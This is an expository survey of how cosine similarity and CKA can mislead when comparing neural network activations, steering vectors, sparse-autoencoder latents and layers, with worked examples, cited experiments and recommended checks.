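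Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show that a small offset in a neuron's activations can make cosine similarity a poor test of what the neuron represents. They compared 18 ways of scoring whether a text explanation fits a neuron. Each score compares two lists with one entry per input: the neuron's activation, and whether the input contains the concept in the explanation. On neurons whose concepts were known, they checked whether correct explanations scored higher than wrong ones. Cosine similarity came second on average, just behind Pearson correlation. Then they added 1 to every activation of the concept neurons in a bird classifier. In their table, the performance of cosine similarity (on a scale where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.90 to 0.04, though their text gives 0.99 and 0.01. Every other score performed exactly as before, including Pearson correlation,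 which is the cosine after subtracting each list's mean. The offset made each neuron look nearly always active, so concepts that are nearly always present got higher cosine scores.

### Outlier coordinates

Subtracting the mean removes the effect of a coordinate that is large and steady, but does little about one that varies far more than the others. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found both kinds of coordinate in the language models of the time and showed that these coordinates had led researchers to a wrong conclusion.

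Earlier work had found that almost any two words had a cosine near 1 in the last layer of GPT-2. In the last layers of several models, cosines between words also had little or no correlation with human judgements of how similar the words were. It seemed that later layers lost general information about word meaning and specialized in the training task. To check this, Timkey and van Schijndel split the cosine into one term per coordinate,

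$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{u_iv_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

and averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. All four models have 768 coordinates per layer, but in the later layers between one and five of them dominated the measure. In two layers of XLNet, a single coordinate supplied more than 99% of the average cosine. In its final layer, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77.

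That coordinate was not constant. If it had been, it would have raised all the cosines together and left their order much the same. When the researchers dropped one coordinate from XLNet's final layer, the new cosines explained only 3% of the variance in the old ones, and different pairs of tokens became the most similar.

They then set each coordinate to zero in turn and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated the cosine had almost no influence on the predictions. The mismatch was milder in BERT. Across the models, these coordinates often affected the predictions somewhat more than an ordinary coordinate did, but far less than their share of the cosine would suggest. Their extreme values tended to occur on full stops and on the first token of the input.

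Standardizing each coordinate, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, worked best. Cosines then agreed better with human ratings in nearly every layer, and the later layers did at least as well as the middle ones. The activations had therefore contained the information about word meaning before standardization. Subtracting the mean without rescaling helped in most models but failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outlier coordinates still had very large variance.

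These models are small and old, and the human ratings cover only the meanings of single words, so the numbers should not be applied to current models. Standardizing also has the drawback that it rescales each coordinate separately, which makes the result depend on the choice of axes. Rotating the residual stream can therefore change a standardized cosine, though it leaves the raw one unchanged. It is safer to report both and explain any large difference.

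### Scales that training leaves open

Sometimes the training objective itself leaves the scale of each coordinate undetermined. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, study this in recommender systems. A matrix $X$ records which users chose which items, and training finds two smaller matrices for which $X\approx XAB^\top$. Each row of $B$ is an item's embedding, the vector that represents it, and practitioners often use the cosine between two rows to judge how similar the items are. One common objective is

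$$\min_{A,B}\ \|X-XAB^\top\|_F^2+\lambda\|AB^\top\|_F^2 .$$

The predictions and the loss depend on the matrices only through the product $AB^\top$. Replacing $A$ with $AD$ and $B$ with $BD^{-1}$, for any invertible diagonal matrix $D$, therefore leaves both unchanged but changes the cosines. For example, two items with embeddings $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ have a cosine of 0. Tripling the first coordinate of both raises the cosine to 0.8, and tripling the second instead lowers it to −0.8, but the model recommends the same items in all three cases. When the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items, one choice of $D$ makes every item orthogonal to every other.

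Steck and colleagues also simulated 1,000 items in five known clusters. Three moderate choices of $D$ produced very different similarity matrices from the same trained model.

The freedom to rescale disappears if the penalty is $\lambda(\|XA\|_F^2+\|B\|_F^2)$, which acts on the two factors separately. This fixes their relative scale, much as penalizing squared weights fixes the balance between a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights. The factors can still be rotated, but rotation doesn't affect cosines. The cosines are therefore unique, but the researchers leave open whether they capture similarity of meaning best, and cite evidence that the first objective predicts new data better. They expect similar problems in deep networks, where regularization can differ from layer to layer, but their proofs cover only linear models.

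Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the mathematics and blames the training objective. If training requires every item embedding to have length 1, then rescaling the coordinates will usually break that requirement. For an item with embedding $b_j$, the rescaled vector still has length 1 only if

$$\sum_i\left(\frac{1}{D_{ii}^{2}}-1\right)b_{ji}^2=0,$$

and this must hold for every item at once. Bouhsine concludes that no rescaling except the trivial one survives. The argument overlooks the possibility that positive and negative terms cancel. Take $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, and multiply the first coordinate by $\sqrt{1.5}$ and the second by $\sqrt{0.5}$. Both vectors still have length 1, but their cosine has gone from 0 to 0.5. This can happen only when the items' squared coordinates fail to span all the dimensions, which is unlikely with thousands of varied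 items and a few dozen dimensions. So the reply holds in most practical cases.

Normalizing after training does not help, because the arbitrary scales have already changed the angles. Anyone who uses cosines between embeddings therefore needs to know whether the training loss used normalized vectors. If it did, the cosines are well defined, but whether they track the kind of similarity the user cares about still has to be tested.

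### What value to expect between two directions

The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$. At $d=4{,}096$ the standard deviation is about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.1 between two steering vectors is more than six standard deviations from zero, but this does not necessarily mean that the vectors share something meaningful.

But steering vectors are not random directions. Researchers usually compute them as the difference between the average activations of two groups of examples. If we assign the examples to groups at random, these differences still point mostly along the directions in which activations vary most. With covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the standard deviation of the cosine between two such meaningless differences is roughly

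$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}},$$

where PR is the participation ratio. If the participation ratio is 25, chance cosines have a standard deviation of 0.2 however many coordinates the layer has. If one component holds most of the variance, they can be close to 1 or −1.

Using the same comparison group for both directions raises their expected cosine similarity further. Suppose the direction for anger is the average angry activation minus the average neutral activation, and the direction for surprise is the average surprised activation minus the same neutral average. If the three averages are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, so the angle between the two directions is 60°. Their cosine similarity is therefore 0.5, even though the anger average is no closer to the surprise average than to the neutral one.

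The top of the scale also needs measuring. A direction estimated from a limited sample will not match itself perfectly when someone estimates it again. Suppose that each example's activation difference has length 1 and a cosine of $c$ with the true direction, and that the rest is independent noise. If we estimate the direction twice, from separate halves with $m$ examples each, the expected cosine between the estimates is about

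$$r=\frac{c^2}{c^2+(1-c^2)/m}.$$

With 125 examples in each half, $r$ is 0.93 when $c=0.3$ but only 0.56 when $c=0.1$. In the second case, a cosine of 0.5 with some other direction is nearly as high as the data allow.

Kuli applied this check to Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time. To compute directions for "angry", "happy", "sad" and "surprise", Kuli took the average activation for recordings with each emotion and subtracted the average for neutral recordings. Kuli computed each direction twice, using separate halves of the ten speakers. At layer 24, the "angry" direction from one half had a cosine of 0.65 with the "angry" direction from the other half and 0.60 with the "surprise" direction. The "happy" direction had a cosine of 0.60 with the other "happy" direction and 0.59 with the "surprise" direction. The "sad" direction was more distinct, since the cosine between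 its two versions was 0.58 higher than its cosine with the closest other emotion.

Without the self-comparison, a cosine of 0.60 would suggest two related but distinct directions. Dividing by the geometric mean of the two self-cosines roughly corrects for noise. If "surprise" matches itself about as well as "angry" does, the corrected cosine is $0.60/0.65$, or 0.92. Using separate speakers also matters, because when Kuli used all ten speakers for every direction, the cosines between different emotions were higher, and about a third of that apparent similarity came from the shared voices.

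Steering partly followed this pattern. Kuli added each direction while Moshi read out neutral sentences, then scored the speech with emotion2vec. Speech steered towards "sad" received an average "sad" probability of 0.65, higher than real sad speech did. Steering towards "angry" and "surprise" reached only 25% and 30% of the scores for real speech, and in both cases "happy" received a higher probability than the requested emotion. "Happy" itself steered fairly well, reaching 76%, although its self-match led by a margin of only 0.01. So the margin separates "sad" from the other three emotions but doesn't predict how well those three steer relative to each other. About half of the shortfall for "angry" may come from Moshi's difficulty in producing angry speech at all, since its score was low even when Kuli made it re-render real angry recordings. The study tested four emotions in one model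 and used a classifier, with no human listeners, to score the speech.

A linear probe on the same layer distinguished angry from surprised recordings with 88% accuracy, so the similar directions did not show that Moshi confused the emotions. Each direction was computed by subtracting the neutral average from an emotion's average. All the directions therefore include whatever separates lively speech from neutral speech, and this shared part can be much larger than the differences between emotions.

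Removing the part that the directions have in common made their cosines look more distinct, but did not reliably make steering more specific. When Kuli removed it completely, the cosine between "angry" and "happy" fell from 0.69 to −0.56, and the probability of "angry" under steering fell from 0.18 to 0.02. Removing half of it instead raised the probability of "angry" to 0.29, above that of "happy". For "surprise", removing any of it made steering worse.

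### When similar directions have different effects

A simple calculation shows why cosines constrain effects so weakly. Suppose that some output score changes by about $g^\top v$ when we add a small unit vector $v$ to an activation, where $g$ is the gradient of the score. For two unit vectors with cosine $c$,

$$|g^\top v_1-g^\top v_2|\le\|g\|\sqrt{2(1-c)} .$$

At $c=0.98$ the difference can be as large as $0.2\|g\|$. With 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically changes the score by only about $0.016\|g\|$, so the difference can be almost 13 times as large as this typical effect. The cosine would have to exceed 0.9998 to bring the difference down to that size.

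Orthogonal directions can have the same effect. If $u$ is a unit vector orthogonal to $g$, the directions $(g/\|g\|+u)/\sqrt2$ and $(g/\|g\|-u)/\sqrt2$ have a cosine similarity of 0, and each produces 71% of the largest change any direction could produce.

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, added a misleading cue to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain wrong answer. They then tried to steer language models towards mentioning the cue in their written reasoning. In Qwen-3.5 9B, the steering vectors from three question sets and from all three combined had pairwise cosines of 0.30 to 0.64, far above the paper's comparison scale of $1/\sqrt d$. Yet steering had almost no effect on two of the question sets. On the third, GPQA, the model mentioned the cue about five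 percentage points more often, in a test with 136 questions.

The researchers also used examples written from templates to build one vector for each of four cues in two sizes of the same model, Gemma-3 4B and Gemma-3 12B. At a middle layer, the average cosine between these vectors was 0.88 in both models. But only the larger model responded reliably to steering, which raised mentions of the cue by 26 points on MMLU, another of the question sets. The researchers measured the cosines at a layer chosen for the comparison and steered at others, so the steering results don't directly test those particular vectors. Still, the cosines did not distinguish the model that could be steered from the one that could not. Much of the similarity may come from the templates, since vectors built from similar wording are likely to be similar.

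Nguyen and colleagues also report that similar behaviour does not require similar directions. Vectors they found by optimization had cosines of at most 0.04 with the difference-of-means vectors, and they describe the effects as comparable. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the cosines and the large effects come from different benchmarks. The cosines come from GPQA with the professor cue, where even in the 12B model the difference-of-means vector raised mentions by only 6 points, with a margin of error of 9. The large effects, 24 to 28 points for all four ways of building a vector, come from MMLU.

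A vector trained on BBH, the remaining question set, had a cosine similarity of 0.04 with the MMLU vector but still increased mentions on MMLU. But the researchers added the BBH vector at layer 3 and the MMLU vector at layer 10. The layers in between can turn one direction into another, so a low cosine similarity across layers does not show that the network uses the vectors differently.

### When agreement does predict steering

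Cosines have worked better for checking whether the examples behind a single direction agree. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), a master's thesis by Joschka Braun (not the Braun who studied linear networks), tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Each example pairs an answer that shows the behaviour with one that does not. The steering vector is the average difference in activations between the paired answers, and the predictor is the average cosine between the individual differences and that vector.

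Across the 36 datasets, steering had larger effects and pushed fewer answers in the wrong direction where this cosine was higher. Both correlations were statistically significant. A plausible reason is that no single vector can represent the behaviour well if the differences point in many directions. Parts of the thesis had appeared in a workshop paper, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), so the two are not independent evidence.

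The thesis also contains evidence that higher agreement doesn't cause better steering. Joschka Braun tried seven types of training prompt. Adding an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour made the activation differences agree so well that ten examples were often enough for a stable vector, but no type of prompt steered clearly better than the others. A likely explanation is that the same instruction appears in every pair and adds the same component to every difference. This shared component would raise the cosine between differences, just as a shared offset does between activations.

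Vectors from different types of prompt had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but their average effects were similar, and they mostly succeeded and failed on the same datasets. Their effects on individual questions agreed much less and were negatively correlated for some pairs of prompt types. Two directions can therefore look interchangeable on average even when they change different answers.

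The distance between the two groups of activations predicts steering success less reliably than agreement does. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relation between the size of the average activation difference and how strongly steering brought out the behaviour. In the thesis, datasets on which steering worked well tended to have larger differences and less overlap between the two groups along the steering vector. Both results may be right, because the 2025 paper measured success from the text the model generated, while the thesis measured it from the model's preference between two given answers.

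### Matching the latents of sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder gives every latent two directions. The encoder direction $w_i$ and a bias $b_i$ determine when the latent is active, and the decoder direction $v_i$ is what the latent adds to the reconstruction:

$$f_i(h)=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^\top h+b_i),\qquad \hat h=b_0+\sum_i f_i(h)\,v_i .$$

Researchers often match latents from two autoencoders, or look for duplicates within one, by finding pairs whose decoder directions have high cosine similarity. This comparison doesn't use the encoder, which determines when a latent is active, so high similarity doesn't show that two latents are active on the same inputs.

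Two latents can have identical decoder directions and never be active together. For example, if $v_1=v_2$, $w_2=-w_1$ and both biases are zero, the first latent is active only when $w_1^\top h$ is positive and the second only when it is negative. Latents with orthogonal decoder directions are always active together if they have the same encoder direction and bias.

Nor does a high cosine guarantee similar effects on the output. Let $a$ and $u$ be orthogonal unit vectors, and suppose that the later layers respond to $u$ and ignore $a$. Take

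$$v_1=\cos\theta\,a+\sin\theta\,u,\qquad v_2=\cos\theta\,a-\sin\theta\,u .$$

The cosine similarity of $v_1$ and $v_2$ is $\cos2\theta$, which is 0.98 when $\theta=0.1$. Yet they push the output equally far in opposite directions. We can bring the cosine as close to 1 as we like by making $\theta$ smaller, though this also shrinks their effects on the output.

These constructions prove that the inference is invalid in general, but they don't show that it usually fails in trained autoencoders, where training partly ties a latent's encoder to its decoder. A researcher can reasonably use cosine similarity to find candidate latents, then check them by comparing when they are active and what happens when they are ablated. Ablation matters because alignment can be a poor guide to which latents drive the model's answers, as in Tiwari and colleagues' honesty experiment.

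The best match among many directions should also be compared with the highest cosine expected by chance. Among $N$ random directions, the highest cosine with a given direction is about $\sqrt{2\ln N/d}$. For 65,536 latents in 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.07, more than four times the standard deviation for a single pair. It is higher if the directions are concentrated in a smaller subspace.

Low cosines within one dictionary can make steering more selective, at least at the layer where it is applied. Adding $\alpha v_i$ to an activation changes the input to latent $j$ by $\alpha\,w_j^\top v_i$. If each latent's encoder points roughly the same way as its decoder, and the decoders are nearly orthogonal, this change is small for every latent except $i$. Kuli's emotion directions fit this account, though they come from averages and not from an autoencoder. Three of the directions had cosines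 of 0.89 to 0.94 with a component they shared, while "sad" had a cosine of only 0.245 with it. "Sad" was also the only emotion that steering brought out without another emotion appearing strongly. Later layers can still mix separate directions, so orthogonality at one layer does not ensure separate effects on the output.

### Checks to run on a cosine

For cosines between activations:

- Compute the score three times: raw, after subtracting the mean, and after standardizing. Take the mean and standard deviations from a broad sample of inputs and say which sample it was. If the three scores disagree, list the coordinates that contribute most.
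- Do not subtract the mean of just a few vectors. If $n$ vectors of equal length sum to zero, their average pairwise cosine is exactly $-1/(n-1)$, so four vectors would average −0.33 whatever they represent.
- For learned embeddings, find out whether rescaling the coordinates could leave the training loss unchanged. If it could, rescale them and see whether the conclusion survives.

For cosines between directions:

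- Shuffle the labels, recompute both directions many times, and use the resulting cosines as the chance level. If both directions share a comparison group, keep that group fixed and shuffle only the other labels. An untrained copy of the network gives a further baseline.
- Estimate each direction from two halves of the data that share no examples, and preferably no speakers, topics or templates. Comparing a subset with the full sample is too lenient, because the examples they share push the cosine up. With pure noise, 150 examples out of 500 would already match the full set at $\sqrt{150/500}$, or 0.55.
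- Add each direction at the same layer and with the same strength, and compare the effects input by input. If the claim is that two directions do the same thing, this comparison tests it directly, and the cosine does not.

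## Comparing layers and models with CKA

CKA has become a standard way to compare layers and models, partly because it ignores shared offsets and works for layers of different widths. But it is still a cosine similarity between centered Gram matrices, so a few large entries in those matrices can determine its value.

### From activations to a score

Take a layer with a single unit whose activations on three inputs are 0, 3 and 6, and another layer with a single unit whose activations are 0, 0 and 3. Subtracting the means gives $(-3,0,3)$ and $(-1,-1,2)$. Multiplying the values for every pair of inputs gives the two Gram matrices:

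$$K=\begin{pmatrix}9&0&-9\\0&0&0\\-9&0&9\end{pmatrix},\qquad L=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&-2\\1&1&-2\\-2&-2&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the two matrices' matching entries and adding up the products gives 81. Treated as vectors, the matrices have lengths 18 and 6, so CKA is $81/(18 \times 6)$, or 0.75. With one unit in each layer, CKA is the squared correlation between the two units.

With many units, CKA combines squared correlations between the layers' principal components. Let $u_i$ be the unit vector that holds the values of component $i$ of the first layer over all inputs, let $\lambda_i$ be that component's variance, and let $u'_j$ and $\lambda'_j$ be the same for the second layer. Kornblith and colleagues show that

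$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\lambda'_j\,(u_i^\top u'_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\lambda_j'^2}} .$$

CKA weights each match between components in proportion to the product of their variances. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), the main alternative at the time, weights all components equally, including the many low-variance ones that may be mostly noise.

Kornblith and colleagues preferred CKA because of a simple test. They trained ten convolutional networks of ten layers each on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, starting from different random weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer of another and counted how often it was the layer in the same position. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time. Linear regression managed 45.4%, and the best variant of CCA 15.1%. (On transformers the contest was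 much closer. Every measure did reasonably well, and one variant of CCA was slightly ahead of linear CKA.)

They also showed that CKA can be useful for studying a single network. When they made a network eight times deeper, its accuracy fell, and more than half of its layers were very similar to the last one as measured by CKA. This was consistent with the accuracy of linear classifiers trained on each layer, which stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

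The matching test is good evidence that CKA can identify corresponding layers in networks that someone has trained in the ordinary way.

### One input in a thousand

Suppose a layer's activations for 1,000 inputs scatter evenly in 100 dimensions, with variance 1 in each. Copy them, then move a single point in the copy a distance $c$ in some direction. The other 999 points stay exactly where they were. As $c$ grows, the moved point dominates the copy's Gram matrix, which approaches $c^2ww^\top$, where $w$ is nearly 1 for the moved input and nearly 0 for the rest. If $K$ is the original Gram matrix and $\hat x$ the original position of the point, then

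$$\mathrm{CKA}\to\frac{w^\top Kw}{\|w\|^2\,\|K\|_F}\approx\frac{\|\hat x\|^2}{\|K\|_F}\approx\frac{p}{n\sqrt p}=\frac{\sqrt p}{n}.$$

With $p=100$ and $n=1{,}000$ this is 0.01, although the two sets of activations agree on 99.9% of the inputs. A finite distance is enough to lower the score substantially. It falls to about 0.5 when the point is 13 times as far from the centre as a typical point and accounts for only about a seventh of the total variance. CKA compares squared variances, so a component with a modest share of the variance can have a large share of the score.

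In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this result, in which a group of any size moves together. The limit depends on the group's share of the inputs, on how far its mean was from the overall mean before the move, and on the participation ratio, which replaces $p$ when the variances are unequal. If the next layer's weights are orthogonal to the direction of movement, its output does not change.

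One experiment used a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and its activations for 10,000 images in the last layer before the output. Moving the activations for all images of one class, in a direction that took none of them across the boundaries between classes, quickly reduced CKA between the original and moved sets to almost 0. A single linear classifier could still label both sets with over 90% accuracy. Moving the activations for just one image also lowered CKA, but they had to be moved much farther.

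### Choosing the score in advance

Davari and colleagues then trained networks to produce chosen CKA scores. They started with a network that classified CIFAR-10 images with 85.9% accuracy and computed CKA between every pair of its layers, which gives the kind of map researchers use to describe architectures. They then continued training the network to match a target map while keeping its original outputs. In separate runs, the target was a high score between all layers, a low score between all layers, or a picture of a Christmas tree, a goblin or a carrot. The resulting maps resembled their targets, and accuracy stayed between 85.3% and 85.7% in the runs that used linear CKA.

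The network reached a high CKA score between its first and last layers because training had moved the activations for a group of images from a single class far away from those for the other images. Nobody had specified this change, which is the same one the theorem uses.

Two networks that are both right 85% of the time can make different mistakes. The training goal did penalize changes to the outputs, but the accuracies alone don't show how well the outputs were preserved on individual images. Davari and colleagues also say that many applications may never encounter the transformations they studied. They are most concerned about models whose training nobody has controlled or documented, such as weights downloaded from the internet.

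### The block structure episode

A few extreme inputs can also dominate CKA without anyone arranging it. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Thao Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) computed CKA maps for image classifiers of different sizes. The maps of the larger networks contained a big bright square, which they called the block structure, where a long run of consecutive layers were all very similar to one another. It also appeared in smaller networks trained on less data, so they concluded that it arises when a network's capacity is large relative to its training set.

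They already knew that a single principal component held most of the variance in these layers and passed through them almost unchanged. Removing that component nearly erased the block. A short calculation shows why. Suppose two layers share one component that holds half the variance in each, and the other half is spread evenly over 100 components that have nothing to do with each other. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2+100\times0.005^2}=0.99 .$$

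In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) found what the component represented. Most images had small values along it, but a few had values orders of magnitude larger. Those few all had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another with the same architecture but different initial random weights. Solid-colour images, made by copying one pixel from these backgrounds, produced even larger activations. The block disappeared in all three networks the researchers examined when they left out the 10% of images with the largest values, and in one of them leaving out 1% was enough.

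The 2020 conclusion about capacity still holds, since the block does appear in networks that are large for their data. But the map does not show that all these layers represent the images in the same way, because it mainly reflected how the layers treated a small set of images with a certain background. There is separate evidence, which does not depend on CKA, that some of the layers are redundant, since deleting some of them in the 2020 experiments hardly affected accuracy. The researchers could also remove the block without losing accuracy by penalizing any layer in which the first component held more than 20% of the variance.

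These experiments used image classifiers trained on small datasets, and the researchers say that language models need separate study. Language models may have similar problems, because those that Timkey and van Schijndel examined had extreme activations on full stops and on the first token of the input. Recomputing CKA without the tokens that have the longest activation vectors is therefore a worthwhile check. If the score changes a lot, it mostly describes those tokens.

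### Why small samples inflate the score

Now suppose that the two layers have nothing in common. Each has $p$ units, and every activation is independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The matrix $Y^\top X$ has $p^2$ entries. Each is a sum of $n$ random products, so its expected square is $n$, and the numerator of CKA is about $np^2$. The matrix $X^\top X$ has $p$ diagonal entries of about $n$, and roughly $p^2$ others whose expected square is $n$, so its squared length is about $pn^2+p^2n=np(n+p)$. The same holds for $Y^\top Y$, which gives

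$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{np^2}{np(n+p)}=\frac{p}{n+p}.$$

With 4,096 units and 1,000 inputs, two layers of pure noise have a CKA score of 0.80. The score falls to 0.29 with 10,000 inputs and to 0.05 with about 78,000.

Unrelated layers usually score lower than this with real activations. If the noise varies more in some directions than in others, the same calculation gives the formula with the participation ratio in place of $p$. At a participation ratio of 25, unrelated layers score only about 0.02 with 1,000 inputs. So the width of a layer doesn't tell us how large the problem is. We can measure the problem directly by shuffling the order of the inputs in one layer, so that each activation is paired with the wrong input, and computing CKA again.

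The inflation comes from the diagonals of the Gram matrices. The inner product of an activation with itself is about $p$, while the inner product of two unrelated activations is around $\pm\sqrt p$. Both tables therefore have large entries in the same places, whatever the layers compute. A standard correction sets the diagonals to zero. If $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ are the uncentred Gram matrices with zeros on the diagonal, then

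$$\mathrm{HSIC}_1=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right]$$

is an unbiased estimate of the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), the quantity in the numerator of CKA. The last two terms do the work of subtracting the means. Debiased CKA uses this estimate in the numerator and in both factors of the denominator. For unrelated layers it is close to 0 and can be slightly negative. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith used it in 2020 so that they could compute CKA in small batches without the batch size affecting the result. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, cite a 2024 paper by Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe as showing that the uncorrected score can come close to its maximum when there are few inputs for the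 number of units.

Debiased CKA still has some bias, because a ratio of unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. They study a distance made from the same ingredients,

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2=\mathrm{HSIC}(X,X)+\mathrm{HSIC}(Y,Y)-2\,\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Y),$$

where each Gram matrix is first divided by the number of units. This is a sum, so unbiased estimates of the three terms give an unbiased estimate of the whole. If $M$ is the number of inputs, $N_X$ and $N_Y$ are the numbers of units, and $\epsilon=1/M+1/N_X+1/N_Y$, then the variance of the estimate is at most a constant times $\mathrm{CKD}^2\epsilon+\epsilon^2$. The bound doesn't get worse as the inputs become more complex. It does imply that adding inputs eventually stops helping if there are few units, and Xiong and colleagues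 recommend sampling about as many of one as of the other.

That advice is mainly for neuroscientists, who can record only a small sample of the neurons in a brain region. Someone with a model's weights can record every unit and only needs enough inputs. The centered kernel distance also depends on the overall scale of the activations, which can change without affecting a network's outputs. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and don't claim their distance is better than CKA in general.

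### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Debiasing doesn't help when two layers are similar only because they receive the same inputs. Suppose that each layer multiplies the input matrix $X$ by its own random matrix $W$ with $m$ columns, whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance $1/m$. The expected Gram matrix is

$$\mathbb E\left[XWW^\top X^\top\right]=XX^\top .$$

If two layers are wide and have learned nothing, their Gram matrices are both close to that of the inputs, and therefore to each other, so CKA between the layers is close to 1.

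Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on random labels and with an untrained one. The early layers had fairly high CKA scores in both comparisons, although their filters looked completely different and linear probes showed that they were not equally useful. The effect can be even larger in language models. Usama and Chang report that training lowered the average CKA between models from 0.864 to 0.612.

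Usama and Chang also cite a 2022 paper in which Cui and colleagues call for "deconfounded" similarity to address this problem. One way is to regress each layer's Gram matrix on the Gram matrix of the inputs and compare the residuals. Another is to report scores for untrained copies of the same networks alongside those for the trained ones. This comparison is especially necessary for claims that models converge on shared representations as they grow.

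### Variance is not use

CKA weights components by their variance, but a network may rely on components with little variance. The layer in the earlier example has one direction of variance 100 and ten of variance 1. If we delete the ten small directions, CKA between the original and the damaged layer is $100/\sqrt{10{,}010}$, or 0.9995, even though the damaged layer has lost any information that was only in those ten directions.

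Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested CKA on BERT, an early language model. They deleted the principal components of its last layer one at a time, starting with the smallest, and trained a probe on the remainder to tell positive from negative film reviews. They counted a change as noticeable when the CKA distance between the original and reduced layers reached the distance between the same layer in two copies of BERT trained from different random weights. The distance reached that threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components. By then the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%.

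They compared CKA with two other measures. One was a weighted version of CCA. The other was orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap:

$$\min_{R^\top R=I}\|Y-XR\|_F^2=\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\,\|X^\top Y\|_* ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Researchers usually rescale both sets to length 1 first. Procrustes distance reached the standard when 85% of the components were gone and the probe's accuracy was 70%. Weighted CCA reached it at 55% and 75%. However, weighted CCA was too sensitive to random differences, since it rated layer 7 of one BERT as closer to every other layer of the same network than to layer 7 of the other copy.

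When two layers have the same components with different variances, CKA depends on products of the variances, which are the squared singular values, while Procrustes distance depends on the singular values themselves. In the example with ten deleted directions, the overlap that corresponds to Procrustes distance, $\|X^\top Y\|_*/(\|X\|_F\|Y\|_F)$, is 0.953, which is about 90 times as far below 1 as CKA is.

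Ding and colleagues then ranked many networks and layers by their distance from a reference and checked whether the ranking correlated with differences in performance. The table gives some of the rank correlations for language models.

| What varied | Performance measure | CKA | Procrustes | Weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and random start | Probe accuracy on film reviews | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
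| Deleted components and random start | Probe accuracy on film reviews | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Random start of fine-tuning | Accuracy on sentences that defeat a common shortcut | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Random start of pretraining and fine-tuning | Accuracy on questions about numbers | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Procrustes distance was always close to the best measure, though CKA was slightly better at telling layers apart. The first two rows measure what a probe can decode, so they are weak evidence of what the networks use. None of the three measures did very well on the last two rows, which concern the networks' own answers, and all three were nearly useless on the questions about numbers.

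Because CKA is invariant to rotation, it also can't show how a layer divides its work among units. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits and gave some of them an extra training goal that pushed each hidden unit to specialize in one digit. Average CKA was 0.976 both between ordinary networks and between specialized and ordinary ones. Yet the specialized networks' pathways for each digit were more separate, and they classified slightly fewer heavily blurred images correctly (28% instead of 32%). The CKA values were correct by CKA's own definition, but a claim about circuits or individual units needs a measure that takes units into account.

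### Language models with similar activations and different answers

Usama and Chang asked whether language models that have similar activations also reason alike. They gave 800 questions on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions to 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and computed CKA from the activations at the last token of each question. The average CKA between models was 0.897 on questions that at most four models got right, and 0.830 on questions that at least ten got right. Similarity was also higher on the harder questions when they counted how often two models had the same nearest neighbours for a question, and in two models of about 70 billion parameters.

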